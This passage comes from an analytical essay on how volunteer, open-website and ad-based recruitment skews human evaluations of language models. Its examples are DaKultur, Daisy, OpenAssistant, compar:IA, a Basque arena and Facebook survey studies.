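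The comparison has a further problem because participants reported where they grew up, while the official figures record where people live now, and many young people move to Copenhagen or Aarhus to study. A better benchmark would be where today's adults grew up. The regional counts for 2006, when a participant aged 25 would have been in primary school, are a rough substitute. The eastern regions then had 45 percent of the population, which would make the skew 26 points instead of 24.

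Immigration adds some uncertainty because about 16 percent of Denmark's residents were born abroad. Many of them also grew up abroad, so they count toward a region's population but have no Danish region of upbringing. A test of how well a chatbot serves everyone in Denmark should include them. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe their participants as native speakers, which would exclude many immigrants, but the form did not ask about native language.

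An evaluator could correct the regional skew by reweighting. The 16 participants from Jutland, Funen and the rest of the west would each count almost twice, and the effective sample size would fall from 55 people to about 43. That loss is moderate, but three people would represent all of North Jutland. Reweighting by region would also not correct the skew in education. If the western participants were mostly students in Copenhagen, it would give more influence to people who had left the west.

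### Topics and approval by group

Food was the most popular topic, with 19 percent of the prompts, followed by traditions (15 percent), lifestyle (11 percent), and social norms and trivia (just under 10 percent each). Only nine of the 346 prompts were about work, so a model could fail all nine and lose less than 3 percentage points. One participant asked which Danish university was best for learning about AI, the kind of question one would expect from people recruited by a notice on campus.

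Recruitment may explain the shortage of questions about work, since students have less reason than employees to ask how to request a raise. But nobody has given the same task to a sample of other Danes, who might also prefer to ask about food. The instructions, which told participants to ask about things such as norms, art, laws, customs and habits, probably had some influence too.

Participants mostly asked for facts and seldom described a difficult social situation for the model to resolve, probably because such prompts take longer to write. They also avoided politically and morally charged subjects, even though the study was anonymous. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the prompts cover concepts on which Danes largely agree. If so, the regional skew should matter less than it would in a dataset about, say, immigration policy.

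Women asked more about food, lifestyle, education and norms, while men asked more about politics, trivia and geography. Because equal numbers of women and men took part, this difference should not distort the overall mix of topics much, provided that both groups wrote a similar number of prompts. It would have distorted the mix if the study had recruited mainly in a computer science department and ended up with 50 men.

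Participants under 30 and those from the Capital Region approved slightly more answers than others did, and the researchers note that the models seem to suit young men from the capital slightly better than other people. The Capital Region was over-represented, and the under-30s probably were too, although the paper shows ages only in a bar chart without counts. Both skews would raise the acceptance rate.

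The regional effect is likely to be small. If participants from the Capital Region approved 5 percentage points more often than everyone else, their 13-point overrepresentation would raise the score by less than 1 point. The east-west skew is larger, but it would move the score by 5 points only if people from the east approved about 20 points more often than people from the west, which would be a large difference.

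These differences between groups might arise because young men from the capital ask easier questions, judge more generously, or ask about places and habits on which the models answer better. Every participant saw the same three models, so the differences don't come from some groups having better models. But each person judged only the answers to their own prompts, so the study cannot separate the effect of the question from the effect of the judge.

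Topic choice probably explains some of the difference between men and women. SnakModel's advantage over the other two models was larger on lifestyle and norms than on trivia, geography and politics. For food and traditions, its acceptance rate was more than ten times as high as theirs. The models did slightly better with men, even though women chose several of the topics on which SnakModel gained most. This is possible because a large gain over weak competitors can still leave a low acceptance rate, but it suggests that topic alone may not explain the difference.

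Comparing women's and men's approval within each topic would be a simple check, but splitting 346 prompts across 12 topics and a category for everything else would leave an average of about 13 prompts per gender in each category. The comparison would also miss differences within a topic, such as between a question about the year of a famous battle and one about the name of a village priest.

A better way to isolate the effect of who judges would be to have new people judge the existing answers, as Santy and colleagues did with older datasets. If women and men judged the same answers differently, the prompts could not be the cause. The five Danish speakers who checked the data only confirmed that the prompts were culturally relevant and the judgements coherent, according to the *DaKultur* dataset page on Hugging Face.

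Chance alone may explain the differences. If the correlation between results from the same person is 0.2, the 28 women's prompts carry about as much information as 81 independent ones, and so do the men's. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates for SnakModel would then be about 8 points. It would be much larger for men under 30 from the capital, a group that must have been very small because only 25 participants of any age or gender grew up in the Capital Region.

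### How far to trust the 42 percent

Treating the 346 prompts as independent gives SnakModel's acceptance rate a 95 percent range of about 37 to 48 percent. Allowing for several prompts per person, at the same assumed correlation of 0.2, widens the range to 35 to 50 percent. The website gave every participant an anonymous session number, but the released fields listed on the Hugging Face page include only each participant's region, age range and gender, with no identifier linking each person's prompts. Other researchers therefore can't calculate the correct error bars from those fields alone.

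The sample includes no one aged 70 or over, a group that makes up 15 percent of Denmark's residents and about 20 percent of those aged 20 and over. Even if the participants perfectly represented everyone from 20 to 69, SnakModel's true acceptance rate among people aged 20 and over could be anywhere from 34 to 54 percent, depending on what the missing group would ask and approve.

Sampling bias is much less likely to have changed SnakModel's first place than its score. Even if people over 70 rejected all its answers and approved every answer from the chat-based model, SnakModel would still lead by 34 to 32. The regional skew is also very unlikely to have changed the ranking. If participants in the east and west wrote the same number of prompts, western Danes would have to approve the chat-based model's answers 52 points more often than SnakModel's to reverse the order, and nothing in the study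 suggests that they would.

SnakModel also scored highest on tests that didn't use volunteers, so campus recruitment can't have influenced those results. On a test of Danish proverbs it scored 71.1, against 57.3 for the chat-based model and 49.1 for the basic one. On questions from the Danish citizenship test it scored 71.9, against 55.6 and 58.5.

The other two models are best treated as tied. The judges approved only about four more answers from the chat-based model than from the basic one, and the citizenship test reversed their order.

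The models tested are now old and were small even in 2023, so the 42 percent figure is almost no evidence of how well current chatbots handle prompts about Denmark. The prompts and the comparison between two ways of training a small model for Danish are still useful.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues recommend the dataset to developers of Danish models as a "representative out-of-the-box solution". In the same part of the paper, they write that it "likely does not capture the full breadth of the Danish cultural landscape", partly because they recruited participants at higher education institutions. These statements are hard to reconcile if "representative" means that the participants resemble the Danish population. They are easier to reconcile if it means that prompts Danes wrote about Denmark represent Danish culture better than translated American questions do. That claim is reasonable,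 but a developer who saw only the word "representative" would probably assume that the participants resemble the population too.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings apply to answers from three old models, so anyone who reuses the dataset to test a new model has to find new judges. They can recruit these judges from the whole country, but the prompts would still carry the skew of the 63 people who wrote them.

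### An official canon instead of volunteers

In *Daisy*, Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) object more to DaKultur letting participants decide what counts as culture than to who wrote the prompts. They cite a prompt asking whether people may pick mushrooms in the forest, which they regard as a test of legal or practical knowledge, and another asking for a plan for a day outdoors in Copenhagen, which is a request for recommendations. In their view, questions about what Danes order at a café and what Danish families are like invite stereotypes. They doubt that a culturally competent answer about families should generalize at all, since families differ by class, region and generation.

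The last point is a serious problem for scoring because one judge may approve a confident description of the typical Danish family, while another approves a refusal to give one. The acceptance rate would then depend as much on the judges' idea of a good answer as on the model's knowledge.

The examples about mushrooms and Copenhagen are less convincing as criticism. DaKultur's instructions mentioned laws and habits, and gave changing a bicycle tyre as an example of a suitable task, so the participants did what the researchers had asked. Even a representative sample of Danes would probably have written practical questions. Those questions are the right ones for an evaluator who wants to know how a chatbot handles ordinary requests from Danish users.

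Nielsen and colleagues built their own test, Daisy, from the Danish Culture Canon, a list of 108 works that the Danish government published in 2006. Expert committees chose the works from fields such as architecture, design, film, literature and music. The researchers gave Gemma 3, a Google language model, the Wikipedia page for each work and had it write five questions with short answers. A native Danish speaker with a background in anthropology checked and corrected the questions and answers. The final test has 741 questions, such as who designed the Panton chair.

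Software scores each answer by comparing its words with those of the stored answer. The score, called F1, runs from 0 for no words in common to 1 for a perfect match. The best of five models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.27. A correct answer loses points if its form differs from the stored one, so this score is not the share of correct answers. For example, question writers had to give full names, so the stored answer for the author of a hymn by N.F.S. Grundtvig should be "Nikolaj Frederik Severin Grundtvig". A model that answered "N.F.S. Grundtvig" would be correct but would score about 0.33.

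Daisy avoids volunteer bias because it uses no volunteer prompt writers or judges. It is also easy to repeat with a new model. But other people's choices still determine its content. Committees picked the works, Wikipedia's contributors decided which facts to record about them, and one person approved every question. This selection process is easier to describe than the self-selection of 63 participants, but it is no more representative of the population.

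Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the canon contains nothing newer than 2006 and favours art that institutions have approved over everyday life and subcultures. They present Daisy as a test of knowledge about one official canon, not of Danish culture as a whole. They also argue that knowing the canon is cultural competence rather than obscure trivia, but this is harder to accept for the questions about the dimensions of artworks or the number of notes in a piece of music.

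Food, traditions, lifestyle and norms account for 55 percent of the volunteers' prompts in DaKultur, and none of them is a field in the canon. Arts, the topic closest to the canon, accounts for 5.5 percent, or 19 prompts, some of which are about television programmes. A model could therefore do well on DaKultur and badly on a test based on the canon, or the reverse.

A survey by INVENT (2022), a European research project, gives some idea of what Danes mean by culture. The project questioned 1,666 people aged 18 to 80 in Denmark, in a sample that matched the population on gender, age, region and education. Respondents had a broad and open understanding of culture in general, which favours DaKultur's approach. But when asked about specific details, they tended towards the traditional view of culture as the arts, which is closer to Daisy's. The wording of a request for cultural questions could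 therefore change their topics considerably, even with a perfectly balanced sample.

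## OpenAssistant and compar:IA: prompts from open websites

DaKultur reached 63 people in two months, and only three of them had grown up in North Jutland. A website that anyone can join may attract thousands of people, enough for small groups to appear in the data. But if the same kind of person keeps joining, the larger sample will be no more representative of the population.

OpenAssistant was a 2023 project to create free training data for chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers. Participants could write prompts, write the replies a good assistant would give, or judge what others had written. The models trained on this data are long out of date, but the project documented unusually well how an open call works.

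### How publicity shaped OpenAssistant

English and Spanish dominate the collection. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the English to the project's origins among English-speaking open-source machine learning programmers, and the Spanish to promotion by well-known figures in Spanish machine learning. They thank Carlos Santana for promoting the site widely to Spanish speakers. They also compare the growth of the project's online community with when YouTube videos about the project appeared, and conclude that media events influenced when new contributors joined.

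English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian together make up over 83 percent of the messages. The other 30 languages therefore average fewer than 1,000 messages each. An evaluator testing a model in one of them would have less data than they might expect from the headline figure.

Promotion of this kind can improve a dataset's coverage of languages, but it may do little to bring in different kinds of people, such as pensioners or people who dislike computers. People who follow a machine-learning expert in Spanish probably have a lot in common with people who follow one in English, including what they would ask a chatbot.

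The team posted a questionnaire on the project's Discord chat server to find out who had taken part. It received 270 answers, equal to about 2 percent of the volunteers. Respondents were 89.1 percent male, with a median age of 26. DaKultur, though far smaller, had as many women as men.

On education, Kilcher and colleagues report "strong diversity". This suggests that respondents had several levels of education, but a group can include every level and still have twice the proportion of graduates found in the population. The median age was 26, so some of the variety may also come from respondents who had not finished their education.

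The survey also has a self-selection problem, as Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge. It could reach only people who used the Discord server and were active around the time of the announcement, and active contributors were more likely to answer. The other answers are consistent with this: more than half of the respondents had already contributed to other community projects, and over 95 percent were glad to have contributed to this one. Someone who tried the website once and found it tedious was unlikely to be on the server to take the survey.

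Men were still almost certainly a large majority of the volunteers, though their exact share is uncertain. If only half of the volunteers had been men, men would have had to be about eight times as likely as women to answer the survey, which is hard to believe. If 80 percent had been men, they would have had to be only twice as likely, which is quite possible on a chat server. The paper's limitations section drops any mention of this uncertainty and gives 89.1 percent as the share of men among "the annotators".

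The large number of volunteers could have made this skew easier to correct. If 11 percent of the 13,500 were women, there were about 1,500 of them, far more people than most evaluations recruit in total. Reweighting them to half of the sample would leave an effective sample size of about 5,200 people. But reweighting requires knowing which messages women wrote, which can't be determined from a separate questionnaire that 2 percent of the volunteers filled in, and without that information a larger sample doesn't reduce the effect of the skew.

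Kilcher and colleagues suggest giving participants a random Wikipedia page as the topic of a conversation. The topics would then probably depend less on the volunteers' interests, although they would also reflect the gaps in Wikipedia's coverage, and the change would not affect who judges the answers.

### A few people who write a great deal

The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, or about 46 each. The average is misleading because a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the data. Kilcher and colleagues expect these users' values and interests to be over-represented.

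The website encouraged heavy use. Volunteers earned points for each task, rose through levels, and could compare themselves on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. They earned extra points when other volunteers ranked their replies highly, and could lose points for spam. The scoring rewarded careful work as well as quantity, but it appealed most to people who enjoy competing and have time for it.

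Writing opening prompts was so popular that the site held a lottery to decide which ones would become full conversations. At release, 52,159 prompts were still waiting, compared with 10,968 completed conversation trees (an opening prompt and all the replies that branch from it). The lottery drew individual prompts, so the people who wrote the most prompts had the most chances. Drawing a person first, and then one of that person's prompts, would have given every prompt writer the same chance.

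Some of the text from heavy users may not have been written by humans. The rules forbade volunteers from pasting in answers from ChatGPT. The team banned people who did and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues still think it possible that some people used automated methods to enter data.

Heavy contributors also make the Discord survey harder to interpret. Because the survey favoured active people, it may describe the writer of a typical message better than the typical volunteer. That is useful for finding out whose prompts are in the data, but the match is only approximate, because the survey counts each respondent once, whether they wrote five messages or 500.

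Moderation probably changed the mix of prompts less than recruitment did. Volunteers and moderators had removed 3,422 (4.6 percent) of the 74,781 messages checked in five languages. They came from the same community as the contributors, so they were poorly placed to notice which kinds of prompt were missing.

### Easy entry at compar:IA

The French government opened its arena, compar:IA, to the public in October 2024. Visitors only have to tick a box allowing reuse of the data before typing a prompt. After voting or reacting to an answer, they see the two models' names and an estimate of the energy the models used. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the arena had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. About 89 percent of the data is in French.

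The site has no accounts, asks no demographic questions, and offers no payment, ranking or badges. The designers wanted to collect as little personal information as possible and to let people with no knowledge of language models start immediately. Every extra question gives a hesitant visitor a reason to leave, and the first to leave may well be the people who are hardest to recruit, so a demographic form could reveal a skew in the sample but also worsen it.

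Termignon and colleagues explain that they can't break the results down by participants' age, occupation, education or region, or weight them to match the population. The 600,000 prompts almost certainly include many from pensioners in small towns, but an evaluator has no way to find them. The team believes that its visitors are more interested in AI and digital tools than other people, and that outreach through schools and institutions reinforces this. That is plausible, but the team can only infer it from how it publicises the site, because nothing in the data could confirm it.

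Even the number of people is unclear. Termignon and colleagues count more than 300,000 unique visitors, or about two prompts each. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open digital tools, calls a similar number "users". Web statistics usually count browsers, so they can count someone with a phone and a laptop twice, and they include people who opened the page but typed nothing.

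For the same reason, heavy contributors can't be identified. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French conversations in which the voter had picked a winner. The published data have no identifier that links one person's conversations, so the researchers could not adjust their error bars for repeat voters. They grouped the votes by calendar week instead and got similar results, but warn that this is no substitute for grouping by person.

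If voters cast ten votes each and the correlation between one person's votes were 0.2, the votes would still be equivalent to about 49,000 independent ones. Random error is therefore unlikely to be the main problem unless a very small group cast a large share of the votes. But a few hundred enthusiasts could have strongly influenced the results without anyone being able to tell.

Termignon and colleagues think that visitors hold back work-related and confidential questions because conversations are published openly. Before publishing, the team also uses a language model to look for personal data and removes the entire conversation if it finds any, which happens in about 5 percent of cases. This protects people who have typed their name into a job application or described an illness, but it probably leaves the open data with too few of the personal requests for which many people use chatbots.

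Termignon and colleagues say they may later add optional questions about broad user categories and familiarity with AI. These would help, but people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't, as on OpenAssistant's Discord server.

### Working back from topics to recruitment

When a dataset contains no information about its participants, the prompts can give some indication of who they are. On compar:IA, natural science, formal science and technology account for 17.67 percent of prompt topics, and education for 14.28 percent. Business, economics and finance come next with 10.10 percent. Food and cooking, the most popular topic in DaKultur, accounts for 2.51 percent.

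Termignon and colleagues suggest, with good reason, that heavy use in schools and universities may explain the first figure. Teachers use the site widely, and the team has developed a workshop called Les Duels de l'IA, in which groups discuss the models' answers. More than 1,400 potential workshop leaders have registered for the material.

The counts in the topic table imply a total of about 822,000, well above the number of prompts, so many prompts or conversations apparently have more than one topic. The 31.95 percent would then be a share of topic labels, and the share of conversations that touch on science or education could be higher.

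Topics alone also can't show how many participants came from schools. Suppose that a fraction *c* of the topic labels comes from classrooms, that science and education make up a share *a* of the classroom labels, and that they make up a share *b* of all the others. The overall share is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*. Solving for *c* gives:

*c* = (overall share − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

If *a* is 60 percent, classrooms supplied 30 percent of the labels when *b* is 20 percent, but only 12 percent when *b* is 28 percent. Both values of *b* are reasonable guesses, because adults also ask chatbots about science and technology, and the category presumably includes engineers' questions as well as pupils' homework.

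Bunka.ai, a startup, analyzed more than 175,000 conversations and found that people mostly asked about scientific topics to learn. This is consistent with classroom use, but also with use by curious adults. The blog post about the analysis is titled "French people using AI", though "visitors to compar:IA" would be more accurate than "French people".

The recorded voting times offer better clues. Researchers could check whether science and education prompts become rarer in the school holidays. Many near-identical prompts within the same half hour would suggest a class doing an exercise. The team could also give schools, workshops and the general public different links to the site, which would show how each visitor had arrived without the need to ask for personal information.

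This matters more as school use grows. PIX, a national service that tests and certifies digital skills, has built compar:IA into its course on AI, and Termignon and colleagues expect it to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. If each typed one prompt, they would supply 71 percent of a combined total of 2.1 million. The published collection had not reached that size by early July 2026, when it contained 641,277 turns (a turn is one prompt with its answers).

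Self-selection by interest in AI should be weaker among students who use the site for a course than among ordinary volunteers, because a teacher who brings a whole class includes the pupils who aren't interested. However, these students make the skew in age stronger, and those who follow the same exercise may write much the same prompt. Termignon and colleagues present the lack of rewards as a reason to see the data as "spontaneous public engagement". That description fits someone who finds the site at home, but not someone who opens it as part of a lesson.

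### What the French leaderboard can support

The published vote totals do not all count the same thing.

| Date in 2026 | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 250,000 | Votes on conversations, and apparently reactions to single answers |
| 8 July | About 208,000 | Reactions in the published dataset |
| 8 July | 137,293 | French conversations in that dataset with a clear winner, one vote each |
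| 27 July | About 242,000 | Counter on the live leaderboard, including ties |

The live counter in July was lower than the February total, so the two can't be running totals of the same quantity. The French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA*, a page that lists the project's earlier datasets, gives 149,000 votes and 92,800 reactions to individual messages. These add up to about 242,000, which suggests that some of the larger totals combine the two. The number of votes used to compute a ranking is relevant to its precision, but none of these numbers helps in judging whom the ranking represents.

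The team published its first leaderboard in November 2025 and updates it weekly. The leaderboard uses a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that rates language models so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. Termignon and colleagues write that the mix of prompts, the user population and self-selection influence the votes. They call the positions "indicative rather than definitive" and describe the leaderboard as educational and exploratory, not a formal benchmark.

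Zilinskas and colleagues show how much the ranking of models can depend on what voters like. They compared the raw ranking with one that adjusts for formatting, length and several features of the language, such as variety of vocabulary. Of the 116 models, 36 moved by at least ten places. On the live leaderboard, which has its own adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 fell from 2nd to 28th.

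This does not show that the raw ranking is wrong. Voters may favour bold text and headings for their own sake, or better models may organise their answers better, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The adjusted rankings did not clearly agree better with the results of tests that use no human votes. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both versions.

For sampling, it matters whether different groups of people share these tastes. If students liked heavily formatted answers more than other adults do, an influx of students would push models that use a lot of formatting up the raw ranking. Nobody can test this on compar:IA, because the votes are anonymous. The effect of formatting may depend on context, though. Answers with more bold text were more likely to win in every topic the researchers tested, but one standard deviation more bold text was associated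 with an estimated 64 percent increase in the odds of winning for politics and only 15 percent for education. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading much into the order of the topics, since some of the estimates are imprecise.

Even if an arena's visitors were representative, the way they use it could make their prompts unrepresentative. In the main analysis, 88.7 percent of the votes came after a single prompt. Termignon and colleagues suspect that visitors often write short questions to test the models instead of bringing a real task, and that the publicity about French language and culture encourages questions on those subjects.

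For the 40 models that appear on both compar:IA and LMArena, a widely used international arena, compar:IA's raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.78 with LMArena's raw ranking for French, where 1 would mean an identical order. This broad agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two websites had different publicity. But both rely on people who choose to visit an arena, so they may share the same skew, and a correlation of 0.78 still allows many neighbouring models to swap places.

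### Registration and a raffle in the Basque Country

Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) attracted many participants to a smaller arena, in Basque, even though they asked visitors to register. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* reports that the arena ran for 14 days and compared 21 chatbots, including many versions of a model that the team was adapting to Basque. About 1,680 people gave 12,890 preferences, nearly eight each. That is about 120 new participants a day, while compar:IA averaged roughly 600 visitors a day, not all of whom voted, in a far more widely spoken language.

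Participants had to state their education and how well they knew Basque before they could contribute. Most had at least a bachelor's degree, and most spoke Basque at a high or native level. An evaluator who had the same information for all Basque speakers could calculate how skewed the sample is.

How much the skew in language skill matters depends on whether participants are judging responses or writing prompts. The arena asked people to judge the quality of the Basque separately from the content, and fluent speakers are better at noticing a wrong verb form. But the data should include prompts from learners if the chatbot is meant for them too. Their prompts may contain mistakes or mix in Spanish words, and a model that handles a native speaker's question well may misunderstand theirs.

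Sainz and colleagues encouraged participation with a raffle and with prizes based on activity. The prizes increased turnout but also attracted people who clicked through comparisons quickly to win. The researchers used automatic rules and manual checks to find these users and ban them. They could do this because everyone had registered, and without accounts it would have been much harder to keep such users from exploiting the prizes.

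Some evidence suggests that the volunteers did not greatly distort the overall ranking. The arena's ranking agreed closely with the models' average results on Basque benchmarks, with a rank correlation above 0.8. However, the arena included some very weak models that almost any group of Basque speakers would have ranked last. The volunteers' tastes could matter more near the top, where the differences are small. GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the arena even though Claude did better on every benchmark the researchers used to compare them.

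### The Danish version of compar:IA

Denmark, Lithuania and Sweden are the three pilot countries for compar:IA outside France, according to the French Ministry of Culture's website. DataEthics.eu reports that the French ministry developed the Danish site, AI-arenaen, and that the Danish Agency for Digitization supports it. Visitors can compare two random models or choose the pair themselves.

By February 2026, the compar:IA data included 1,240 entries in Danish, or 0.31 percent of the total. German, which has many times more speakers, had 1,067, so the Danish launch had probably already raised the number of Danish entries. Termignon and colleagues said that a separate Danish dataset would follow shortly. They aim to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language, at least eight times as many as they had in Danish.

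Even 1,240 is more than three times the number of prompts in DaKultur, but AI-arenaen accepts any question, not only those about Danish culture. For its article, for example, DataEthics.eu used it to ask several models which values American, Chinese and European AI systems reflect. Someone who writes about technology and ethics might well ask that, but it is probably not a common request among Danes in general.

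If the Danish site keeps the French policy of asking nothing about its visitors, researchers won't be able to repeat the regional comparison that revealed DaKultur's surplus of people from Zealand and the capital. A few optional questions might not deter many visitors, since only four of DaKultur's participants left out their gender. But those participants had already agreed to join a study, and casual visitors may be less patient. The Danish team could test this by showing three optional questions to a random one in 20 visitors and comparing how often they and other visitors leave without voting.

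## Recruitment through social media advertising

OpenAssistant and compar:IA had to rely on whoever heard about them. Paid advertisements let researchers choose who receives the invitation, such as women over 60 in North Jutland. Survey researchers have recruited this way for more than a decade, mostly through Meta's Facebook and Instagram, and some have compared their participants with census figures or random samples. Makers of language datasets have published far less about this method.

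### From platform user to participant

An advertisement selects people in five steps, and researchers control only some of them.

| Step | Who drops out | What researchers control |
|---|---|---|
| Using the platform | People without an account | The choice of platform |
| Targeting | Users outside the chosen groups, or whose details the platform has wrong | The groups, but not the platform's data about users |
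| Delivery | Users who seem unlikely to respond or cost too much to reach | The budget and the stated goal, but not the delivery system |
| Clicking | Users who don't find the advertisement appealing | The image, text and any reward |
| Finishing | People who give up partway | The length and difficulty of the task, and any reward |

Recruiting through Facebook favours educated people from the start. Rosenzweig, Bergquist and colleagues (2025) found in *Survey sampling in the Global South using Facebook advertisements* that people who had not completed secondary school were severely under-represented among Facebook users in Mexico, Kenya and Indonesia. Researchers can check for this before buying advertisements, because Facebook gives advertisers estimates of its user numbers by age, gender, education and location.

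Targeting depends on how much the platform knows about its users. Rosenzweig and colleagues found that Facebook's record of gender matched participants' own answers for 99 percent of participants in Mexico but only 76 percent in Indonesia. Education was harder to target. In Kenya, the researchers tried to reach less educated people by targeting users who had left education off their profile, but only 12 percent of respondents had secondary schooling or less.

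At the delivery step, Meta asks advertisers to choose a goal. Neundorf and Öztürk (2023), in *How to improve representativeness and cost-effectiveness in samples recruited through meta*, compared three goals in the UK with the same advertisement for a political survey and about the same spending on each. When the goal was to reach as many people as possible, 655,815 users saw the advertisement, 194 clicked, and six finished the survey. When the goal was clicks, 82,480 saw it and 756 finished. When the goal was completed surveys, 56,486 saw it and 1,032 finished.

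The difference between advertising for clicks and advertising for completed surveys was much larger in Turkey. Advertising for clicks drew 17,906 clicks but only 203 completed surveys, at £1.76 per completed survey. For the same money, advertising for completed surveys drew 4,603 clicks and 1,678 completed surveys, at £0.21 per completed survey. An evaluator who paid for clicks could therefore get many visitors who never write a prompt.

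When researchers optimize an advertisement for completed surveys, Meta first shows it widely, tracks who finishes, and then shows it mainly to similar users. The first people to finish therefore influence who sees the advertisement next. Tracking completions also requires researchers to send Meta information about what people do on the survey website, which some researchers avoid for ethical reasons.

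Many people who click on an ad and start a survey don't finish it. In the surveys by Rosenzweig and colleagues, 46 percent of those who started dropped out in Mexico, 31 percent in Indonesia and 25 percent in Kenya. Even Neundorf and Öztürk's most productive British campaign recruited only one in 55 of the people who saw it. Advertising changes who gets the chance to volunteer, but who ends up in the sample still depends mostly on self-selection.

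### How delivery can skew an audience

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements and showed that delivery alone can skew the audience. Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an advertisement, it runs an auction among the advertisers whose target group includes that user. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also estimates how relevant each advertisement is to the user.

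One experiment ran the same advertisement with the same targeting but different budgets. Men made up more than 55 percent of the people who saw it when the budget was very low, and less than 45 percent when the budget was high. This is probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women, so an advertisement with a small budget loses those auctions.

Ali and colleagues found that an advertisement's content affected who saw it, even when the targeting was the same. An advertisement about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80 percent men, and one about cosmetics an audience that was over 90 percent women. The researchers then made the images so transparent that people saw only a white square. Delivery still differed according to the hidden image, which suggests that software had classified the pictures and that the skew did not depend on users' reactions. A picture of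 a computer in an advertisement for an AI study could plausibly skew the audience in a similar way before anyone clicks.

Meta has since agreed to correct delivery for some advertisements under a settlement with the US Department of Justice. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes the terms. The settlement uses the dissimilarity index to compare the users who were eligible to see an advertisement with those who saw it. The index must be below 0.1 for gender in 91.7 percent of housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, and below 0.1 for race in 81 percent of them.

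According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), the correction covers advertisements for housing, jobs and credit, and other advertisers can get it by labelling their campaign as one of these. Researchers who did this would probably have to give up separate advertisements for each age group or gender, because Facebook had agreed by 2019 to stop advertisers in these categories from targeting by either. The correction makes the audience resemble the platform's eligible users, but it can't add people who have no account or change who clicks.

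Meta has also withdrawn the option to target users by political characteristics, which Neundorf and Öztürk could use in early 2022 but not in June of that year. Results from an earlier year are therefore only a rough guide to what the same campaign would produce now.

### Separate advertisements as quotas

To counteract bias from ad delivery, researchers can divide the population into groups and run a separate advertisement for each. The delivery system can still target the people who are cheapest to recruit within a group, but it can't spend the whole budget on the cheapest group.

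Neundorf and Öztürk tested this in 2021. One campaign used a single advertisement for all adults. Another used 18 with equal daily budgets, one for each combination of three age groups, two genders and three education categories. Both campaigns sought completed surveys. The table compares their participants with weighted results from high-quality national surveys.

| | UK population | UK, one advertisement | UK, 18 advertisements | Turkish population | Turkey, one advertisement | Turkey, 18 advertisements |
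|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 29% | 5% | 11% | 37% | 13% | 30% |
| Aged 35 to 54 | 34% | 11% | 28% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Women | 51% | 39% | 49% | 50% | 25% | 38% |
| No degree | 70% | 34% | 48% | 80% | 20% | 45% |
| Less interested in politics | 43% | 23% | 27% | 48% | 31% | 37% |
| Completed surveys | | 678 | 355 | | 613 | 479 |
| Cost per completed survey | | £0.25 | £0.47 | | £0.19 | £0.25 |

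A single advertisement recruited a British sample in which 84 percent of participants were 55 or older. The skew was even greater when age, sex and education were considered together. Male graduates over 54 made up about 30 percent of the samples recruited this way in the UK, Turkey and Spain, but only 2 to 5 percent of the population. Women under 55 without a degree made up at most 5 percent of these samples, compared with 20 to 30 percent of the population.

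Separate advertisements improved nearly every figure but did not remove the skew, partly because Neundorf and Öztürk set a budget for each group rather than a number of participants. Each age group in the UK had a third of the money. If Meta spent it evenly, a participant under 35 cost about £1.40 and one over 54 about 26 pence. At those prices, a sample with the right age mix would cost about 70 pence per person, nearly three times as much as with the single advertisement. That is still cheap, although the price would probably rise as the campaign ran out of young people willing to answer.

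The correction worked least well for interest in politics, which the advertisements did not target. In the Czech Republic, separate advertisements raised the share of women from 20 to 53 percent, close to the population's 51. But the share of people with less interest in politics rose only from 22 to 28 percent, compared with 82 percent in the population. People willing to answer a political survey without pay tend to like politics, whatever their age or gender. An evaluator who advertised for prompt writers would probably recruit too many people interested in AI for the same reason.

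Rosenzweig and colleagues set target numbers for each group, which is closer to a true quota. They recruited 5,168 people in Mexico, 1,528 in Kenya and 3,277 in Indonesia. But they missed the target in 49 of 66 groups in Kenya, and they recruited nobody in 67 of 272 groups in Indonesia. Most of those 67 were groups of people over 50.

The researchers compared the results with national censuses. The gender balance was close to the census figures in each country. Even after weighting, participants were more educated than the population in all three countries, younger in Kenya and Indonesia, and older in Mexico. The Kenyan sample also contained far too many people from towns and cities. Some of the remaining gaps in age and education arose because the researchers capped the weights so that a few rare participants would not count too heavily.

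The Indonesian survey shows why such a cap can be sensible. Rosenzweig and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which people choose between a safe and a risky response to a disease. People usually prefer the safe option when the question describes lives saved and the risky one when it describes deaths. The unweighted Indonesian results followed this pattern, but after weighting, the preference for the risky option when the question described deaths almost vanished. The few participants over 50 had answered differently, and their answers had an average weight of more than two.

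These skews can also affect the opinions a survey measures. In Mexico, 44 percent of the Facebook participants gave environmental protection the highest priority over economic growth, compared with 20 percent in a nationally representative survey. Rosenzweig and colleagues think the difference in education is the likely cause, since more educated people tend to worry more about the environment. The national survey used face-to-face interviews, which may also explain some of the gap.

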